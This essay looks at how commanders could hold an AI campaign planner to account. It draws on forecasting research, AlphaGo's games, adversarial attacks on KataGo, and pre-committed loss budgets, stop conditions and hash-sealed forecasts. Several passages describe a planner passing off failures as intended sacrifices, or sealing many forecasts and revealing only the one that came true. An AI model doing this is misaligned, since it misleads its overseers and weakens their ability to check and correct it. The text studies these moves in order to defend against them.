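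The people closest to the events did not know the target either. R. V. Jones, an Air Ministry scientist who received the same decoded messages as Winterbotham, said that the message Winterbotham remembered did not exist, and recalled going home that evening wondering where the bombers would go. Keith Batey, one of the codebreakers, wrote that they "did not break any key for several days" before the raid, as The Week's *History detective* reports. Churchill was being driven out of London that afternoon when he read the latest intelligence and told the driver to turn back. He sent some of his staff to a shelter and went up to the Air Ministry roof to watch for an attack on London that never came.

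McIver's article appeared in the magazine of a society of Churchill's admirers, and much of its testimony comes from Churchill's private secretaries, who had reasons to defend him. But the Air Staff note, which doesn't rely on their testimony, shows that Britain tried to stop the raid. At 3 a.m. on November 14, the Air Staff ordered a counter-plan that included jamming the radio beams that guided the bombers, attacking their airfields, and concentrating night fighters and anti-aircraft guns against them. These measures failed to protect Coventry.

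Churchill never used the sacrifice as an excuse. Other people invented the story more than thirty years later. Although it makes him look ruthless, it replaces confusion over conflicting reports with a deliberate choice by someone who knew everything, and Heuer warned that people prefer that kind of explanation. Admirers of a planning system could similarly claim that it meant to lose a bridgehead, even if the system never made that claim itself.

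### Judging a strategy by its result

Morgan's victory and the Russians' failure to take Kyiv are not enough reason to believe his account and dismiss theirs, because his victory owed a good deal to a misunderstood order. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000), the political scientist Richard Betts sets out the arguments of skeptics who doubt that anyone can tell a good strategy from a lucky one. Strategists have to choose before they know what will happen, while historians judge them afterwards. Almost any gamble can be defended in advance, and whether it later looks like genius or folly depends on whether it worked.

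One of Betts's examples is Churchill's decision to fight on in the summer of 1940, after France had fallen. Churchill hoped that bombing, blockade and revolts in occupied Europe would wear Germany down, but these were nowhere near enough. Britain ended up on the winning side largely because Hitler invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States in 1941. Churchill could reasonably hope for American help, but he could not count on either event. Most people now consider his decision one of the great decisions of the century.

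Unlike the skeptics, Betts thinks sensible strategy is possible, though difficult and risky. His argument still limits what a result can show about a strategy. Suppose a good strategy wins 60% of the time in some kind of war and a poor one wins 40% of the time. One victory then raises the chance that the strategy was good from 50% to only 60%. One defeat lowers it to only 40%, so Russia's failure at Kyiv is weak evidence that the plan was bad from the start. Zabrodskyi and colleagues think the plan could have succeeded if the army had carried it out competently. Their evidence that the withdrawal was unplanned comes from the orders, so it would be just as strong if Russia had gone on to win the war.

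### Experts whose forecasts failed

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes collecting political forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. They gave more than 80,000 probability estimates. When forecasts failed, he asked the experts to explain. Some said they had been wrong only about the timing. Others said that an outside shock had upset a sound forecast, or that they had nearly been right. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power, for instance, could point to the hardliners' coup of August 1991, which they thought had almost succeeded. Still others said they had made the right mistake, because it was safer to overestimate a danger than to underestimate it.

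Runyan and Harris recount that Tarleton blamed his defeat at Cowpens partly on "some unforeseen event" of a kind that could upset even the best plans.

Any of these defenses can be true, so Tetlock tested whether they changed his results. He adjusted his scoring to give experts credit for near misses and for erring on the safe side. The experts who relied most on these defenses were those he called hedgehogs, who explained events through one big idea. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that none of the adjustments closed the gap between hedgehogs and the better forecasters. Collins adds that hardly anyone excused a rival's failed forecast as a near miss. A staff can quickly check itself by asking whether the system's defenders would have accepted the same explanation from a human planner who had lost the same bridgehead.

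Tetlock also asked some experts to estimate in advance how likely an event would be if their own view was right, and how likely if a rival view was. He could use the ratio of these estimates, called the likelihood ratio, to calculate how far each expert should change their mind after the outcome. Those who turned out to be wrong changed their minds much less than their own estimates required, and many found reasons to ignore the result.

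Experts who plead bad timing or a near miss still admit that something did not go as forecast, whereas people who call a loss an intended sacrifice claim that they forecast it. None of Tetlock's adjustments would help with that claim.

### Why the people in charge accept the excuse

The general approved the first crossing, and that alone may make the system's explanation more attractive. Barry Staw tested the effect of responsibility in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play an executive at a struggling company. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, and the others were told that an earlier executive had already chosen. All the students then saw several years of results, in which the chosen division had either improved or declined. They then divided another $20 million between the two.

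Students gave a declining division about $13 million on average if they had picked it themselves, and about $9 million if someone else had. Divisions that had done well got about $9 million or less, whoever had picked them. Giving a struggling division more money can be reasonable, since it may need the money more. But its needs were the same whoever had picked it, so students gave the extra $4 million or so because they had picked it themselves.

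The students were spending imaginary money, and no one had offered them an excuse. A general who has lost several hundred real soldiers has a stronger reason to believe that the loss served a purpose, and the system supplies that purpose. It would therefore be sensible to include an officer who had no part in approving the first crossing in the decision on the second.

People may also accept the explanation simply because it comes from an AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested deference to machines in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system, depending on their group, and could change their answer.

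People who knew least about AI tended to distrust its advice slightly. Those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and this excess trust leveled off among the most knowledgeable. If the same holds in a headquarters, the officers most likely to trust a planning system too much may be those who have taken a short course on it and seen a few impressive demonstrations.

The experiment differs from the bridgehead case and doesn't show whether officers would believe an AI that explains away a defeat. The participants were members of the public, and they received the advice before anything had gone wrong. An aircraft is also either friendly or hostile, so a wrong answer can be discovered.

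### Plans abandoned too early

Commanders sometimes give up on good plans, though research on failing projects can make persistence look like a vice. In late April 1863, the Union general Joseph Hooker marched much of his army around the flank of Robert E. Lee's far smaller Confederate force in Virginia, which put Lee in serious danger. On May 1 Hooker's leading troops ran into resistance. He called them back to defensive positions around Chancellorsville, over the protests of some of his generals, and Lee seized the initiative and beat him. Nobody can prove that Hooker would have won by pressing on, but when he changed his mind he had lost very little and still had a large advantage in numbers.

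Chip Heath's experiments in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (1995) found the same mistake. People who had set themselves a budget sometimes stopped investing when they reached it, even if the next dollar would return more than a dollar. A general who has read about Staw's students and resolves never to add to a losing investment could make Hooker's mistake instead. At the bridgehead, he can avoid both mistakes by asking what the army would now gain and lose by crossing again, whatever it has already lost.

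### What a government says and what its staff knows

A false public explanation does not prove that commanders are fooling themselves. In October 1914 a German mine sank the British battleship *Audacious* off the coast of Ireland. The Admiralty refused to admit the loss until after the war ended in 1918, to keep Germany from learning how small the British fleet's advantage had become. Passengers on a nearby liner had watched the ship go down, and the Germans soon found out. But the British admirals knew how many battleships they had and could plan accordingly.

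Russia's commanders also knew more than its spokesmen admitted. According to Zabrodskyi and colleagues, the commanders could see by the third day after the invasion began that the plan had gone badly wrong. The air force started changing its tactics, and the navy held back a planned landing on the Black Sea coast. The spokesmen may have talked of a planned regrouping to keep up morale at home or to save face in the negotiations, and neither purpose required the generals to believe it.

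The ground forces near Kyiv adapted more slowly. Many units had received their orders only 24 hours before the invasion and did not know how their role fitted into the wider plan. Once the plan failed, commanders often did not know where their troops were, and fresh units kept driving down the same roads into the same ambushes. Zabrodskyi and colleagues also blame a culture that rewards dishonest reports. If an army tells the public comforting stories, it may struggle to keep them out of its internal reports.

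A general may have good reasons to let a spokesman describe a lost bridgehead as a feint. The enemy might believe it, and so might the soldiers who have to cross next. But the staff still need to know what the planners expected to happen on the far bank.

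## Sacrifices and blunders by game-playing programs

A Go program estimates its chance of winning after every move, so anyone with the log can see the estimate at the time. Armies rarely leave such a record. Go is also the source of move 37, the apparent mistake that Hill and Blair present as a model of brilliant machine advice.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. The stones never move, but a player can capture a group by surrounding it completely, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's program AlphaGo combined a search through possible moves with two neural networks. According to Google DeepMind, one network selected moves and the other predicted the winner. In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

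### Move 37

On move 37 of game 2, AlphaGo placed a stone where commentators thought no strong player would, and they took it for a mistake. Google Arts & Culture reports that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose that move. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind and so is not a neutral judge, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

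Better evidence came from KataGo, a later and stronger program that was not involved in the match. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) used it to review the game and found that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

Move 37 is still a poor comparison for a lost bridgehead, because AlphaGo gave nothing up by playing it, so nobody had a loss to explain. The move also puzzled Fan Hui, a professional player advising DeepMind, for only about ten seconds before he saw how the stone worked with the others on the board.

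### Game 4

AlphaGo won the first three games, often with moves that looked wrong. In game 4 it began playing baffling moves again. These were mistakes, but commentators wondered at the time whether they were another strategy that would pay off later.

On move 78 Lee wedged a stone into the middle of the board, and AlphaGo replied badly. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis's messages from that day. He first wrote that AlphaGo thought it was doing well, then explained that he meant only the output of its value network, which predicts the winner. That output was around 70% at move 79 and "dived on move 87", so AlphaGo's estimate still favored it for eight moves after the blunder. It resigned after move 180.

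Hassabis also said that AlphaGo had given Lee's move less than a one in ten thousand chance, so it had hardly searched the replies. It had given about the same odds to move 37, its own discovery, so a move it rates as unlikely can be a strong option for the program or a disastrous one for its opponent to find.

Move 78 may not have been sound, although commentators called it brilliant. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that Redmond, a professional who had commented on the game live, reviewed it and decided the next day that the move didn't work. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) found that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after the move. If the move was unsound, AlphaGo's 70% estimate was reasonable until it replied, but it then misjudged the position its own bad reply had created.

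### The group that died in game 5

AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program, became famous among chess players for sacrificing pawns and pieces to gain advantages that took many moves to appear. AlphaGo did something similar in game 5. The estimates from before and after it did so come from Fan Hui's commentary, which DeepMind published six months after the match with what the American Go E-Journal (2016) calls the program's real-time assessments.

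In *Challenge Match*, Fan (2016) puts AlphaGo's chance of winning at 56% after move 26. On move 58, AlphaGo made an exchange that let Lee kill a whole group of its stones, which looked like another blunder. But Fan checked the data and found that the estimate had barely changed. AlphaGo then gained a lot of territory at the bottom of the board, where the dead stones were useful because they threatened to come back to life. The estimate was above 70% by move 68, 84% by move 90 and 92% by move 144. Lee resigned at move 280.

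Fan calls the choice foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move, and thinks AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game there. He also suspects that the unexpected gain made Lee complacent and led him to play too safely on move 79. AlphaGo chose the moves most likely to win, by any margin, so it could throw stones away as long as it stayed ahead. The loss was neither a brilliant sacrifice nor a serious blunder. A military planner that optimized only for capturing the port might waste a brigade in the same way, and its claim that the plan could absorb the loss would be true.

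People watching live had little chance of telling these games apart. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), Redmond compares an apparent mistake in game 5 to the one in game 4 and says it was hard to tell who was ahead at any point.

Seeing AlphaGo's estimate would not have helped observers at first. Fan took the steady estimate in game 5 as a sign that the program was not confused, but in game 4 the estimate had held up for eight moves because the program was confused. A planner can remain confident because it understands its loss or because it has not noticed its mistake. The difference between the games showed over the next eight or nine moves, when AlphaGo gained territory that anyone could see on the board in game 5 and its estimate collapsed in game 4.

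### The running estimate as a public forecast

By 2026, broadcasters were showing win estimates on screen during games. Each estimate is a public forecast of a result that will be known within hours. People can collect thousands of positions that a program rated at 70% and count how many of those games it won. If it won only half, they know to discount its estimates. A sound estimate also shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. People can check both things without understanding why the program plays as it does.

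In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He began each game with two extra stones to make the match fairer. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that the broadcast put his chance of winning at 99% at the start, with a lead of about 18.5 points. He lost the first game. In the second his chance dipped to 89% during a fight in the center, but he won. In the third his chance never fell below 95%, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), and he won the match 2-1.

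If Shin had really had a 99% chance of winning each game, he would have had only about a 3% chance of losing any of the three. Nobody in the Go world seems to have read the figure that way. Many experts thought that even one win would be a success, and Shin said he had never beaten a program of that strength in practice with the same head start. The discrepancy probably arises because these programs learn by playing themselves. Their estimates are roughly the chance of winning if a very strong program took over both sides, but Shin had to play the rest of the game himself. A campaign planner's 90% could likewise hold only if every brigade carries out its orders as well as the simulated ones did.

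### Asking a second program

A second program can check a suspected sacrifice without anyone having to explain the move. An analyst has the second program estimate how good the player's position is with best play, first just before the doubtful move and then just after it. A large drop in the estimate suggests a blunder. If the estimate hardly changes, the loss did little harm to the player's chances, and the second program can play the game out many times from there to show what the player got in return.

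The second program used to check a move has to be strong enough, since a weak one might have called move 37 a mistake, as the commentators did. It also evaluates the position without accounting for the opponent. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* describes an unconventional move that KataGo made at the start of the first game. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but it also made his month of preparation useless. A second program would have recorded a small error, even though the move helped KataGo win.

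Hill and Blair compare their proposal for cross-checking to artillery, where a battery fires only after independent calculations of its aim agree. This check works as long as the calculations don't all contain the same mistake.

### The ring that KataGo could not see

Several of the best Go programs made the same mistake. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network on any position, but had no access to the network's internal workings. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

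The attacker won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that was already much stronger than any human. The researchers then let KataGo search 10 million steps before each move, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. A human player can easily learn to avoid this. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. The attacker is otherwise so bad at Go that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

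KataGo was about to lose to a player that couldn't beat an amateur, but a spectator who saw the ring forming would have had every reason to trust it. It was far better than any human, it had often been right when it looked wrong, and it put its chance of winning above 99%. But its skill in ordinary games was very little evidence that it had judged this position correctly, because its opponent had chosen the position as one that KataGo misjudged.

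Two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, shared KataGo's weakness. Without any further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the attacker should have won almost no games. Humans who understood the trick did much better, and used it to beat both programs and others. So several Go programs might all have rated the ring as safe. An enemy also may not need a copy of the army's planner if it can practice on a similar one.

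### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with a ring. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of its games against the repaired program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions that had practiced more on such positions. They also tried two repairs of their own: training an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, and building a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network.

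| Program attacked | Repair | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Still more practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
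| New program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs can't be ranked from the table because the attackers differ from row to row. Every repair failed against an attacker that had trained on the repaired program, and every win in the table came from some version of the ring.

The repairs did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research, the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 steps instead of 4,096. A fresh attacker beat the nine-round program in 81% of games when that program searched 512 steps, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness. KataGo would give up two stones for no reason, which let the attacker revive a dead group, though a charitable observer could easily have called the move a sacrifice.

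They suspect the way these programs train is at fault. A program that only plays itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so that opponent doesn't exploit them.

When a human objects to a strange move by KataGo in an ordinary game, KataGo is still more likely to be right. The attacks on KataGo matter for war because an enemy will look for situations that the planner handles badly. The enemy would find this harder than the researchers did, because it couldn't practice over millions of games against a frozen copy of the planner unless it stole one.

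### What Go has and war lacks

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should have been an easy case. The programs were far better than any human, and an attacker could make only a limited number of legal moves each turn. An enemy army has many more options, and it can bring in a new weapon or a new ally during the campaign.

Both players in Go also see the whole board. Programs have beaten professionals at poker, where the cards are hidden, but the contents of the deck are known, whereas a military planner may not know how many brigades the enemy has.

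Go also has a clear score. A dead group loses its owner a certain number of points, and a win by half a point is a full win. In war, a general who takes the port has still lost the soldiers at the bridgehead, and the government may decide that the port was not worth the loss. Without an agreed score, people can't say what would count as success when a planner gives a plan a 70% chance, let alone collect enough campaigns to check that estimate.

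KataGo could help settle the argument about move 78 four years later because anyone can set up the same board position. The staff can't recreate the situation at the river on day 5, but they could save all the data the system had that morning and give it to a second planner, which might catch an error in the reasoning. If the first system was wrong about where the enemy's reserves were, though, the second would start with the same mistake.

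## What a planner can commit to before execution

A campaign planner won't leave a record like AlphaGo's running estimates unless someone demands one before the campaign starts. For the bridgehead, the general needed to make a commitment on day 1, before anyone crossed the river.

A useful commitment covers the losses the plan may incur, what the army should gain from them and by when, the outcomes the plan rules out, the assumptions it depends on, and the conditions for stopping it. The general can check all of these without following the system's reasoning.

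### A sample for the bridgehead

A plan needs two separate entries for losses. One names any sacrifice the planner intends, such as giving up the far bank. The other is a *loss budget*, the maximum loss the plan allows, by type and date. It separates losses by type because a limit on casualties doesn't cover bridging equipment, which may be harder to replace than ground. It also needs dates, since a single limit for all thirty days would let the planner use it up in the first week.

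Armies already estimate casualties. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) has planners work out where and when casualties might occur and of what type, partly so that commanders can judge how long political and public support will last. A casualty budget is a limit rather than an estimate, so a planner might expect 250 casualties and set a budget of 400.

For the port, the system might have committed to the following on day 1. The numbers are invented.

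| Subject | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Intended sacrifice | The brigade gives up the far bank between day 4 and day 6 (95% likely) |
| Loss budget in the north | By day 6, at most 400 soldiers and a quarter of the bridging equipment; by day 10, at most 500 soldiers and no further equipment |
| Gains | At least one of the enemy's two reserve divisions moves north by day 9; the southern column captures the road junction by day 10 |
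| Ruled out | A second northern crossing before the junction falls; enemy troops on the near bank |
| Assumptions | The enemy has no third reserve division within two days' march of the port; the ferries can bring the brigade back in one night |
| Stop conditions | If losses exceed the budget, northern units hold the near bank until the general decides what to do; if the enemy still holds the junction at midnight on day 10, the southern column halts too |

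Suppose the far bank falls on day 5, with the loss of 350 soldiers and most of the bridging equipment. The system planned to give up the bank, and the casualties are within the budget. But it had allowed for losing only a quarter of the equipment, so at least part of the setback was unplanned. Its order for a second crossing at dawn also contradicts what it wrote on day 1. The general can refuse that order without settling what the system intended.

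A loss within the budget can be called intended only if the system listed it as an intended sacrifice before execution. If the system had named no sacrifice and the brigade lost 300 soldiers, the loss would be within the budget but would still be bad luck or a mistake.

### A commitment that forbids nothing

The system could instead have written this:

> The northern crossing will shape the enemy's deployment and set conditions for the seizure of the port. Some positions may change hands. Commanders should expect temporary losses in the north, which will contribute to the overall effect. The plan will adapt as the situation develops.

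The plan sounds like a military order, but no outcome at the river could contradict it. The planner can say the brigade is shaping the enemy's deployment if it holds the far bank, or call it a temporary loss if the enemy destroys it.

The more outcomes a commitment rules out, the more the general can learn from it. Suppose the general is 70% confident that the plan is sound, and that a sound plan would meet every part of the detailed commitment 60% of the time, but a failing plan only 10%. If the plan meets every part, the general's confidence rises to 93%. If it misses any part, confidence falls to 51%. Any plan would meet the vague commitment, so meeting it leaves confidence at 70%.

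The number of prohibitions matters less than how likely a failing plan is to violate them. A planner could rule out a hundred disasters that no plan would cause, such as losing the capital by day 3, or set a loss budget of 5,000 soldiers for a brigade of 4,000. The general can discourage inflated budgets by comparing them when choosing between plans, so that a planner who asks for too much may lose to one who asks for less.

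People may prefer a vague plan because it lets them avoid blame. Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner, used language models to help design a campaign at US Forces Japan. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) warns that the models readily produce plans that look balanced and complete, but in which nobody has visibly chosen what to risk. Everyone can then deny responsibility, whereas stating an acceptable risk ties the outcome to somebody's decision. His evidence comes from one headquarters where humans still made the plans. But the incentive he describes would also apply to the general, because whoever approves a precise commitment shares the blame when it fails.

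### What armies already write down

Much of the sample is ordinary staff work. NATO planners prepare *branches*, which are options for when something goes unexpectedly well or badly within a phase of an operation, and *sequels*, which are options for what to do next. They also identify *decision points*, events at which they expect the commander will have to make a choice, and list in a table what the commander must know before making each one. In NATO's example, the commander moves to an alternate supply base if the threat of a ground attack has degraded the main one for more than two weeks, the alternate is ready, and local forces can protect it. Planners can write a condition for stopping an operation in the same form.

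The facts a commander needs for such decisions are called commander's critical information requirements (CCIRs). Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a guide from the US military's joint training staff, advises headquarters to develop them during planning, not in the operations center after fighting starts. This is also good advice for stop conditions, because on day 5 the staff will be tired and have a defeat to explain.

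Staffs also measure progress. CIMIC-COE, a center for civil-military cooperation, distinguishes measures of performance, which show whether units are carrying out actions as planned, from measures of effectiveness, which show whether the situation is changing as intended and on time. The crossing on day 2 succeeded by the first measure. Success by the second depends on whether the enemy's reserves went north, and a planner that wants to look good will prefer to report the first. Staffs still need this distinction explained, since ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Operation Assessment* (2026), a manual for the US armed services, has just added an appendix on it.

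These tools are mainly meant to help a commander carry out a plan, not to test whoever wrote it. NATO sensibly tells staffs to keep revising the plan as circumstances change, but a file that the staff updates every night won't show on day 5 what the plan was on day 1. There is also no standard list of outcomes that would count against the plan. The closest thing is the commander's statement of which risks are acceptable and which are not.

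### Assumptions and signposts

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a study sponsored by the US Army at the research institute RAND, describes a method of planning for an unpredictable future. Planners start with a finished plan and list the assumptions it depends on. They pick out the assumptions that are both important and likely to fail, and then look for *signposts*, events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less secure. Finally, they take some actions to protect those assumptions and others to prepare for their failure.

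Listing a plan's assumptions suits an opaque planner because people can question them without knowing how the planner arrived at the plan. A supply officer who has read none of the simulated campaigns can still doubt that the ferries could bring a brigade back in one night. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, recommends showing outsiders a list headed "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of" and letting them find what is missing. In late 2000, Dewar's team noticed that one manufacturing company's plans seemed to assume the economy would keep booming. The head of planning was taken aback, and the market turned before the company had fully considered the problem.

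Good signposts are hard to find. Dewar and colleagues describe a workshop that imagined the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's policeman. The participants could not name a single event that would clearly show this had happened, because even several UN interventions in a row might mean little. A signpost also has to be hard to fake. Radio traffic from a reserve division is a poor sign that the division has gone north, since a few trucks with transmitters could produce it. Photographs of its tanks crossing a particular bridge are better evidence.

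A stop condition has to trigger early enough to leave time to stop the operation. Dewar and colleagues ask whether there will be warning before an assumption fails, and whether that warning will leave enough time to act. If withdrawing a brigade takes two days, a stop condition that gives one day's notice comes too late.

There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar admits that it is hard to count the surprises it has prevented, and the RAND team judged it mainly by whether planners found it useful, which doesn't show that it improved their plans.

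### Sealing a commitment

If the system has to keep its commitment secret from the enemy, it can still prove later what it wrote by publishing a *cryptographic hash* of the document on day 1. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same document always produces the same string, but changing even one comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, it is impractical to work out the document from the string or to find a second document with the same string. When the system reveals its document on day 5, anyone with a computer can hash it and check that the result matches the published string.

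Scientists once used anagrams for this purpose. In 1610 Galileo circulated a scrambled Latin sentence to establish that he had discovered something about Saturn without saying what it was. Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a message about two moons of Mars. Because an anagram can have more than one solution, a cheat could choose between them afterwards. A hash prevents this, as long as nobody breaks the hash function. A system that can plan a brilliant campaign might also be good at breaking hash functions, so it would be wise to keep a printed copy of the plan in a safe as well.

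A short or predictable document also needs a *salt*, a long random string that the planner adds before hashing. Without one, an enemy could hash a few million guesses, such as "The brigade gives up the far bank by day 5", and check whether any matched the planner's hash.

With a *hash tree*, the system can open one line of the document and keep the others sealed. It adds a separate salt to each line and hashes it. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one string is left, which it publishes. To open the line about the sacrifice, it shows that line, its salt and the neighboring string at each level of the tree. For a document of 64 lines, it shows six such strings, which reveal nothing about the other lines. The staff can then recompute the published string. On day 5 the system could keep its plans for the junction secret and still prove that it had expected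 to lose the far bank.

A hash can verify only a document's text. Whoever received the hash has to supply the date, and the hash can't show whether the system believed what it wrote.

### The many-envelopes cheat

The system could seal two documents on day 1, one forecasting that the brigade will hold the far bank and the other that the bank will fall. On day 5 it opens the correct one and never mentions the other. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a system that seals a document for each set can always open one with every answer right, and doing so is no evidence that the plan is sound.

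A single, sequentially numbered register stops a planning system from sealing several forecasts and revealing only the one that came true. Only commitments in the register count, and each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or insert an entry later without changing all those that follow. The staff can then see that the system sealed two documents on day 1, even though they can't read either. The system must open every entry by a fixed date, at least to the judges, and any entry it fails to open counts as a failed forecast.

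The system can hide the same trick inside one document. Line 12 might say that the far bank will fall and line 40 that it will hold, and the system would open only line 12. To prevent this, the army should set a standard form with one line for each question, and the general should choose which lines the system opens.

A contractor could also enter ten systems with ten different plans and later advertise the one whose forecasts came true. So the register has to list every version of the planner that anyone ran for the campaign, including those whose plans the army rejected.

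### Who holds the keys and who judges

Opening a sealed commitment requires its full text and salts. If only the system or its vendor has them, they may go missing when disclosure would be damaging. Custodians outside the campaign's chain of command, such as a records officer at a higher headquarters and a government auditor, should hold copies. They can also split this material among three people so that any two can open the document, even if the third share is lost, but no one can leak it alone.

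Someone independent has to read the text on day 1, because a vague document can be hashed as easily as a precise one. This reader should also settle what the words mean, such as whether the southern column has "captured" the junction if it holds it for an hour and then loses it. People can agree on an answer much more easily before anyone knows whom it will help.

The stop conditions can't be kept secret from everyone at the headquarters running the campaign, because officers can't act on conditions they have never read. The general and one duty officer on each shift should know them.

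Dewar and colleagues note that planners are often not the best people to watch for signposts and should identify who is. At the port, reconnaissance officers could report where the reserve divisions are without knowing what the system had forecast. Officers who had no part in approving the crossing could then compare the reports with the commitment. This fails if the drone pictures reach the officers only through the system's own software, because the evidence used to check the system would then come from the system itself. The officers making the comparison may also have their own motives, especially if they wanted a different plan.

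### If the enemy learns the stop conditions

An enemy that knew 500 casualties in the north would halt the attacks there might do almost anything to inflict them. It could also fake a gain, perhaps by sending dummy tanks north, to keep a failing plan going. Dewar and colleagues describe a similar danger. In their example, someone facing a wild animal should stand still and look fierce, but backing away as a precaution against attack may provoke one. They conclude that some precautions must be kept secret or delayed until the first approach is clearly failing.

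A planner can mostly prevent the enemy from exploiting stop conditions by sealing them before execution. NATO already has a category for information about its own intentions and weaknesses that it must protect, and stop conditions clearly belong in it. The planner can also choose conditions that would be hard for the enemy to bring about. And if meeting a condition requires the general to make a decision instead of retreating automatically, the enemy may suffer heavy losses to trigger it without forcing a retreat.

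Secrecy protects a commitment less over time, because an enemy who watches several campaigns may work out its limits from when attacks stopped. Secrecy also hurts the army, because the fewer people read a commitment, the less likely anyone is to notice that it is padded or vague.

### Room to change the plan

War rarely follows a plan for long. *Plans Are Predictions*, a blog post by a Canadian Army officer, describes a three-phase operation in which each phase depends on the one before and has a 75% chance of success. The plan has only a 42% chance of working as written. Joint Staff J7 writes that commanders of large operations often can't define precise decision points in advance, and recommends regularly reviewing the commanders' information requirements. Denzel writes that campaigns "cannot be both exhaustive and adaptable", because detailed plans make the assumptions in them harder to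 change.

These are good reasons to commit to limits and results instead of actions. The sample leaves out which roads the southern column will take and when its artillery will fire, so the system can change these every hour as long as it stays within its limits. If it needs new limits, it can ask the general and add a new entry to the register, leaving the old one in place. It can also commit to one phase at a time, so that a decent plan isn't almost certain to miss a commitment.

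A commitment made before execution may forbid the best opportunity. Suppose the enemy abandons the far bank on day 7 and the second brigade could cross unopposed. The general would have to approve an exception, and the chance might be gone before he finished reading the request. If he approves exceptions quickly, he will have to trust the system's account of why each one is necessary, and the limits may soon stop constraining the system.

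### Plans with too many branches

A superhuman planner might prepare a different response to every enemy move, and nobody could write all of them down. RAND faced a smaller version of this problem, since a plan with 20 vulnerable assumptions has 1,048,575 possible combinations of failures. Dewar and colleagues recommend studying the 20 failures one at a time and considering a combination only when there is a clear reason to. A planner can also keep a commitment short by setting a loss budget of 500 soldiers, which applies to every branch of the plan, so the planner doesn't have to list the branches.

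The system could also seal its entire collection of branches, since a hash is the same length however large the file is. But a large enough collection has a branch for every outcome, so the system could always point to one that matched, just as if it had sealed many separate predictions and revealed only the correct one. To prevent this, the system would have to attach a probability to each branch before sealing the file. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, it can't claim to have strongly expected every outcome, and judges can score the probabilities afterwards.

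None of this helps much if the branches are very different, because a limit wide enough to cover all of them may rule out almost nothing. RAND's shortcut can also miss failures that are harmless separately but disastrous together, as Dewar and colleagues acknowledge. A planner that works out its next move afresh each morning, as a Go program does each turn, may have no complete set of branches to seal. The general may then have to choose between a plan that is easier to test and one that might be better.

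### When stopping is worse than going on

An army that stops halfway across a river may be in more danger than one that never started or one that finishes crossing. Stopping can also waste a sacrifice, if the army gives up the far bank to take a junction and then halts a day before it would have succeeded. NATO warns that even a planned pause may bring no net gain, because the enemy can also use the time to rest and bring up reinforcements.

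The planner should put its stop conditions where stopping is relatively safe, such as before a crossing rather than during one. It should also say what the troops will do when they stop. In the sample, the northern units hold the near bank, which they can do without more bridges. The general then compares the likely results of continuing and stopping, and is free to continue.

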